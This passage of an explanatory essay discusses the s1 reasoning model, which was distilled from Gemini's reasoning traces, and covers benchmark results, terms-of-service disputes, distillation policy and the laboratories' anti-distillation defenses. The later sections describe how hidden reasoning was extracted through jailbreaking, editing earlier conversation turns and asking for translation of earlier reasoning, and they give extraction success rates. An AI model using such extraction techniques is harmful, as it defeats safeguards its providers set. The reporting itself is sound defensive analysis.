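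These main tests didn't include the 32-billion-parameter model that became s1, but it probably learned from much the same text as the models tested. The s1 team kept test questions out of its own training set, but that didn't change the data Qwen had already been trained on. s1's lead over o1-preview is therefore hardest to trust on MATH500, where it was statistically clearest.

AIME 2025 is the better check because the exam took place after s1's release. With budget forcing, s1 scored 36.7% on it, down from 56.7% on the 2024 exam, while R1 fell from 79.8% to 70.0%. Memorization of the older problems is unlikely to explain all of s1's drop, since s1.1 started from the same model and fell only from 56.7% to 50.0%. Memorization doesn't explain away the benefit of fine-tuning either, because Hochlehnert and colleagues found a larger gain for the 7-billion-parameter models on the new exam (from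 7.3% to 21.0%) than on the old one (from 12.3% to 19.0%).

On that newer exam, s1.1 also scored about the same as DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter distilled model, which got 49.6% after training on 800 times as many examples. Both still solved about six fewer problems than R1.

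## What did s1 show about learning from a competitor's model?

Google sells access to Gemini, the model that generated s1's reasoning traces. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid using Google's services, including the Gemini API, to "develop models that compete with the Services". The clause appears in both the May 2024 and April 2025 versions, so it almost certainly applied when the s1 team collected its traces.

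In 2024, a neighboring clause banned attempts to extract or replicate the underlying models. By April 2025, it also covered reverse engineering and the underlying data. TechCrunch's *Researchers created an open rival to OpenAI’s o1 ‘reasoning’ model for under $50* already mentioned reverse engineering in February 2025, so Google may have made the change before s1 came out.

Whether s1 broke Google's rules depends mostly on what "compete" means. The wording fits the stricter reading, under which s1 did break them, somewhat better. The clause concerns models rather than sales and makes no exception for universities or free releases, and anyone could download s1 and offer it to customers. One can still argue that s1 took no business from Google, because the team gave the model away and ran no paid service.

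TechCrunch asked Google for comment but published no answer. The Verge, which quoted the clause in *Researchers trained an OpenAI rival in half an hour for less than $50*, did not get an immediate answer either. The risk was small in practice. A year later, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that academics used to worry a great deal about such terms, but that the worry faded in late 2024 and no company had acted against a smaller model builder.

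### OpenAI's complaint against DeepSeek

OpenAI, by contrast, accused DeepSeek of breaking its terms by using its models' outputs to build a competitor. Wildeford writes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News in January 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" of this. Unlike Google at the time, OpenAI did not show users its models' reasoning traces. As Lambert describes the accusation, DeepSeek extracted them by jailbreaking the API, or tricking the model into revealing what OpenAI had set it to withhold.

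DeepSeek responded in September 2025, in documents released with its Nature paper. According to Scientific American, the company said R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' output. DeepSeek was denying deliberate copying, which does not rule out accidental exposure, since recent web text includes some of ChatGPT's writing. Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. The s1 case is simpler because Muennighoff and colleagues named the teacher model and published its reasoning traces.

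Many people had little sympathy for the laboratories, which had trained their own models on other people's work. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. When Anthropic made its own accusations against Chinese companies in February 2026, the headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, included the jibe "How the turn tables".

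The laboratories also learn from one another. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* quotes Elon Musk's testimony in his court case against OpenAI. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether Musk's company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk first said that AI companies generally distill one another, then answered "Partly." His testimony suggests that outsiders aren't the only ones who train on a competitor's output, though it doesn't excuse a customer who breaks a contract.

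### What protects an expensive model?

TechCrunch asked what "moat", or lasting advantage over competitors, a company has if someone can closely replicate its multimillion-dollar model for very little money. The Verge went further and suggested that small, cheap models might show that the industry doesn't need to spend billions.

s1 came within one AIME problem of Gemini Flash Thinking, but it was not the close copy that the question assumed. Competition mathematics is a small part of what customers pay Google for. Gemini can also process images, for example, which s1 can't.

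TechCrunch ended its article by saying that distillation re-creates existing abilities cheaply but does not produce models vastly better than those already available. This is only a tendency. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and credits much of that to good distillation from Opus inside the company. A student model can overtake its teacher if its makers choose the best outputs and add good training of their own. But nobody can collect examples from a model that doesn't exist yet, so the leader stays ahead for at least as long as copying takes.

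A copier also needs a teacher model, a strong starting model and some computing power. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its makers can obtain and how much computing power they have for training. These requirements protect the leading laboratories only while all of them keep their models closed. Alibaba was already giving away the starting model, and by the time of s1.1 DeepSeek was giving away a better teacher under a license that expressly allows distillation.

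Serving users also costs money, because a copied model needs as many processors per answer as an original of the same size. That cost would stop ten researchers from taking over Google's business, but it is less of an obstacle to a well-funded company. Such a company can price a copied model close to the cost of running it, while the original developer also has to recover the cost of research and training.

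s1 showed that others could copy one valuable skill from a company's model using a sample of the ordinary product's outputs small enough to fit in one file, and that the advantage from such a skill may last only months. It did not show that expensive models are worthless. Lambert expects the same pattern with newer skills. In February 2026 he judged Claude unusually good at agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with software tools, but thought this lead would shrink within a few months.

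### From Alpaca to reasoning traces

Stanford researchers, including s1's senior author, Tatsunori Hashimoto, had raised similar hopes with Alpaca in March 2023. They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 52,000 instructions and responses that an OpenAI model had generated. The project cost less than $600. In the team's own blind comparison, Alpaca beat OpenAI's model 90 times and lost 89 times. The team barred commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade developing competing models.

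*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such copies by fine-tuning models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs. Human raters judged about 70% of the answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But in automatic tests of knowledge and skill, the copies closed little or none of the gap between their starting models and ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples did not cover well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style without its accuracy. Using a better starting model improved the copies a lot, but adding more imitation data hardly helped.

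That criticism applies less to s1 for two reasons. Raters can mistake a fluent answer for a correct one, but an AIME answer is a number that is either right or wrong, so style alone can't raise the score. Gemini's reasoning traces also contained much more than Alpaca's examples, which were mostly short responses. The traces ran to thousands of tokens and included the checks and false starts that a polished answer leaves out.

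In other respects, s1's results support the older paper. Gudibande and colleagues had found that imitation could work well for a narrow task, and s1 improved far more in competition mathematics than in science, which depends more on knowledge. They had also stressed the importance of the starting model. s1 was built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was far stronger than the LLaMA models of 2023, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between Alpaca and s1 comes from the traces.

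Anthropic and OpenAI later tested the value of traces more directly. Anthropic used SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software. A student model trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries of the traces scored 71.8%, according to Xu (许, 2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. OpenAI also found an advantage for exact traces in coding and defensive security, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Both companies had an interest in the result because they were defending a decision to hide their traces, but it is what one would expect if students learn from the working as well as the answer. Hiding traces may still have a limited effect, since the student trained on summaries could program well.

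It is less clear what a student model learns from a trace. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, warns against treating traces as a record of thought. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* cites experiments in which models learned to solve problems about as well from false traces with correct results as from carefully chosen ones. The wrong answers in s1K also suggest that a student picks up a way of working more than particular facts. That would also explain the laboratories' experiments, because a summary leaves out most of the steps.

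### Would reasoning ability spread beyond control?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised the policy problem in January 2025, before s1 came out. In issue 397 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, he called DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples the most underhyped part of the R1 release. If that many examples could turn almost any strong model into a reasoning model, controlling AI would take more than controlling chips and electricity. Governments and companies would also have to keep reasoning traces from leaking out of websites and APIs. Clark thought it was already too late for that, because anyone could download R1 and generate as many traces as they liked.

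The s1 result strengthened this argument by cutting the number of examples to 1,000. In *Import AI 399*, Clark wrote that s1 did not approach R1 or o1, but that the point of the research was to describe a simple recipe precisely. He expected tens of thousands of experimental reasoning models in 2025. The same issue covered SYNTHETIC-1, a free collection of 1.4 million examples that Prime Intellect had generated with R1. Clark saw a compounding cycle in which an open model produces training data, the data improves other models, and those models spread further.

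This is awkward for any policy that singles out dangerous models by the size of their training runs. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At the processor speed assumed earlier for Qwen, the s1 run comes to:

6.93 GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 10¹⁹ operations

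s1's fine-tuning used a millionth of the threshold compute. Adding Qwen's pretraining brings the total to about a third of the threshold. A model that is good at school mathematics is not dangerous, but the same method could pass on a more dangerous skill if the teacher model's traces contained it.

Anthropic, by contrast, has argued that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories is not evidence that chip export controls have failed, because much of that progress came from American models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of harvesting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It argued that copying on this scale requires advanced chips, so export controls limit distillation as well as ordinary training. Anthropic is not a neutral judge,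 since it has long supported export controls and competes with the companies it accused.

Lambert is more skeptical of Anthropic's case but supports part of it. The best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, where the student must generate its own attempts. Most of the computation goes into generating them, and another model's outputs can't replace them. He thinks restricting chip sales would have far more effect than trying to stop distillation, which he considers almost impossible to prevent completely. But he also calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute", because a lab short of chips can pay for another company's API and benefit from that company's processors.

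How much a model gains from a competitor's outputs depends on what it has already learned. In its accusation, Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Lambert estimated that the two larger campaigns yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully, but he expected DeepSeek's share to have a negligible effect, even though it was 150 times the size of s1K. The thousand examples in s1K improved Qwen so much because it had never learned to reason at length. DeepSeek had built R1 a year earlier, so it had little to gain from more training of that kind.

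Both arguments therefore hold, for different levels of ability. s1 is good evidence that controls on large training runs can't keep basic reasoning skills from spreading once strong open models exist. The controls can still slow anyone trying to match the best current models, and s1 is not evidence against this because it trailed o1 and R1. How much distillation adds between those levels remains in dispute. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urged policymakers to find out before adding restrictions.

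### How the laboratories closed off their traces

Google stopped showing Gemini's raw traces within months of s1's release. It first removed them from the API, then replaced them with short summaries in AI Studio, its website for developers, at its developer conference in May 2025. Google's *Gemini 2.5* announcement presented the summaries as an improvement for developers, but many developers disagreed. One wrote in a forum thread titled *Massive Regression* that the summaries amounted to "I am thinking…" and that R1 had become more valuable to them than Gemini.

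Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, gave Google's reasons in the same thread. He wrote that very few Gemini app users read the raw traces and that the change did not affect answer quality. He accepted that developers had good uses for the traces and said Google could explore bringing them back to AI Studio. He did not mention distillation. Lambert thinks fear of distillation was "likely" the reason, and adds that prominent early research on reasoning had built on Gemini. s1 fits that description, but Lambert's explanation is an outsider's guess, and Google has not linked the change to s1.

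Google had closed its own source of reasoning traces, but this made little difference to anyone who wanted to repeat the s1 experiment. R1's traces were free, and the s1 team had already got better results with them than with Google's.

Anthropic and OpenAI took much more elaborate measures in 2026. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Xu describes three layers of defense:

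- New API accounts can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation with certain Claude models, which had been a way of coaxing out hidden reasoning.
- Automatic filters catch requests such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. They wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests.
- Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits and have to pay for the requests that the filters block.

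Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts. It acknowledged that some developers would have to update their software and that it had given up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away.

OpenAI reported in September that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and in November it described its defenses in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If someone edits an earlier message, the API now discards the reasoning that followed it.

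Both companies present this as a matter of safety as well as business. Anthropic worries that copied models approach the originals' abilities without comparable safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking. But hiding traces also creates a safety risk. O'Shei objects that users pay for this text and need it, because it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, and without it a faulty agent may run longer before anyone notices.

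In *The distillation panic*, Lambert calls "distillation attacks" a horrible term because it ties a standard research technique to fraud. He thinks the accused companies' wrongdoing was using false identities and extracting information that developers had meant to withhold, which he would call jailbreaking or abuse. He fears that lawmakers who miss the difference will pass rules that hurt Western academics and small companies more than Chinese laboratories. Lambert has a stake in this, since his institute's Olmo models learned from a mixture of open and closed models. But Anthropic also calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", so the disagreement is mostly about where legitimate use ends.

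Anthropic defines distillation attacks as covert, industrial-scale campaigns, which excludes s1, a university project that named its teacher and published its data. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* uses a broader definition, the "systematic and unauthorized use" of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train another. The s1 team's 59,029 queries were systematic. Whether they were unauthorized depends on whether a free research model competes with Gemini, which Google never publicly answered.
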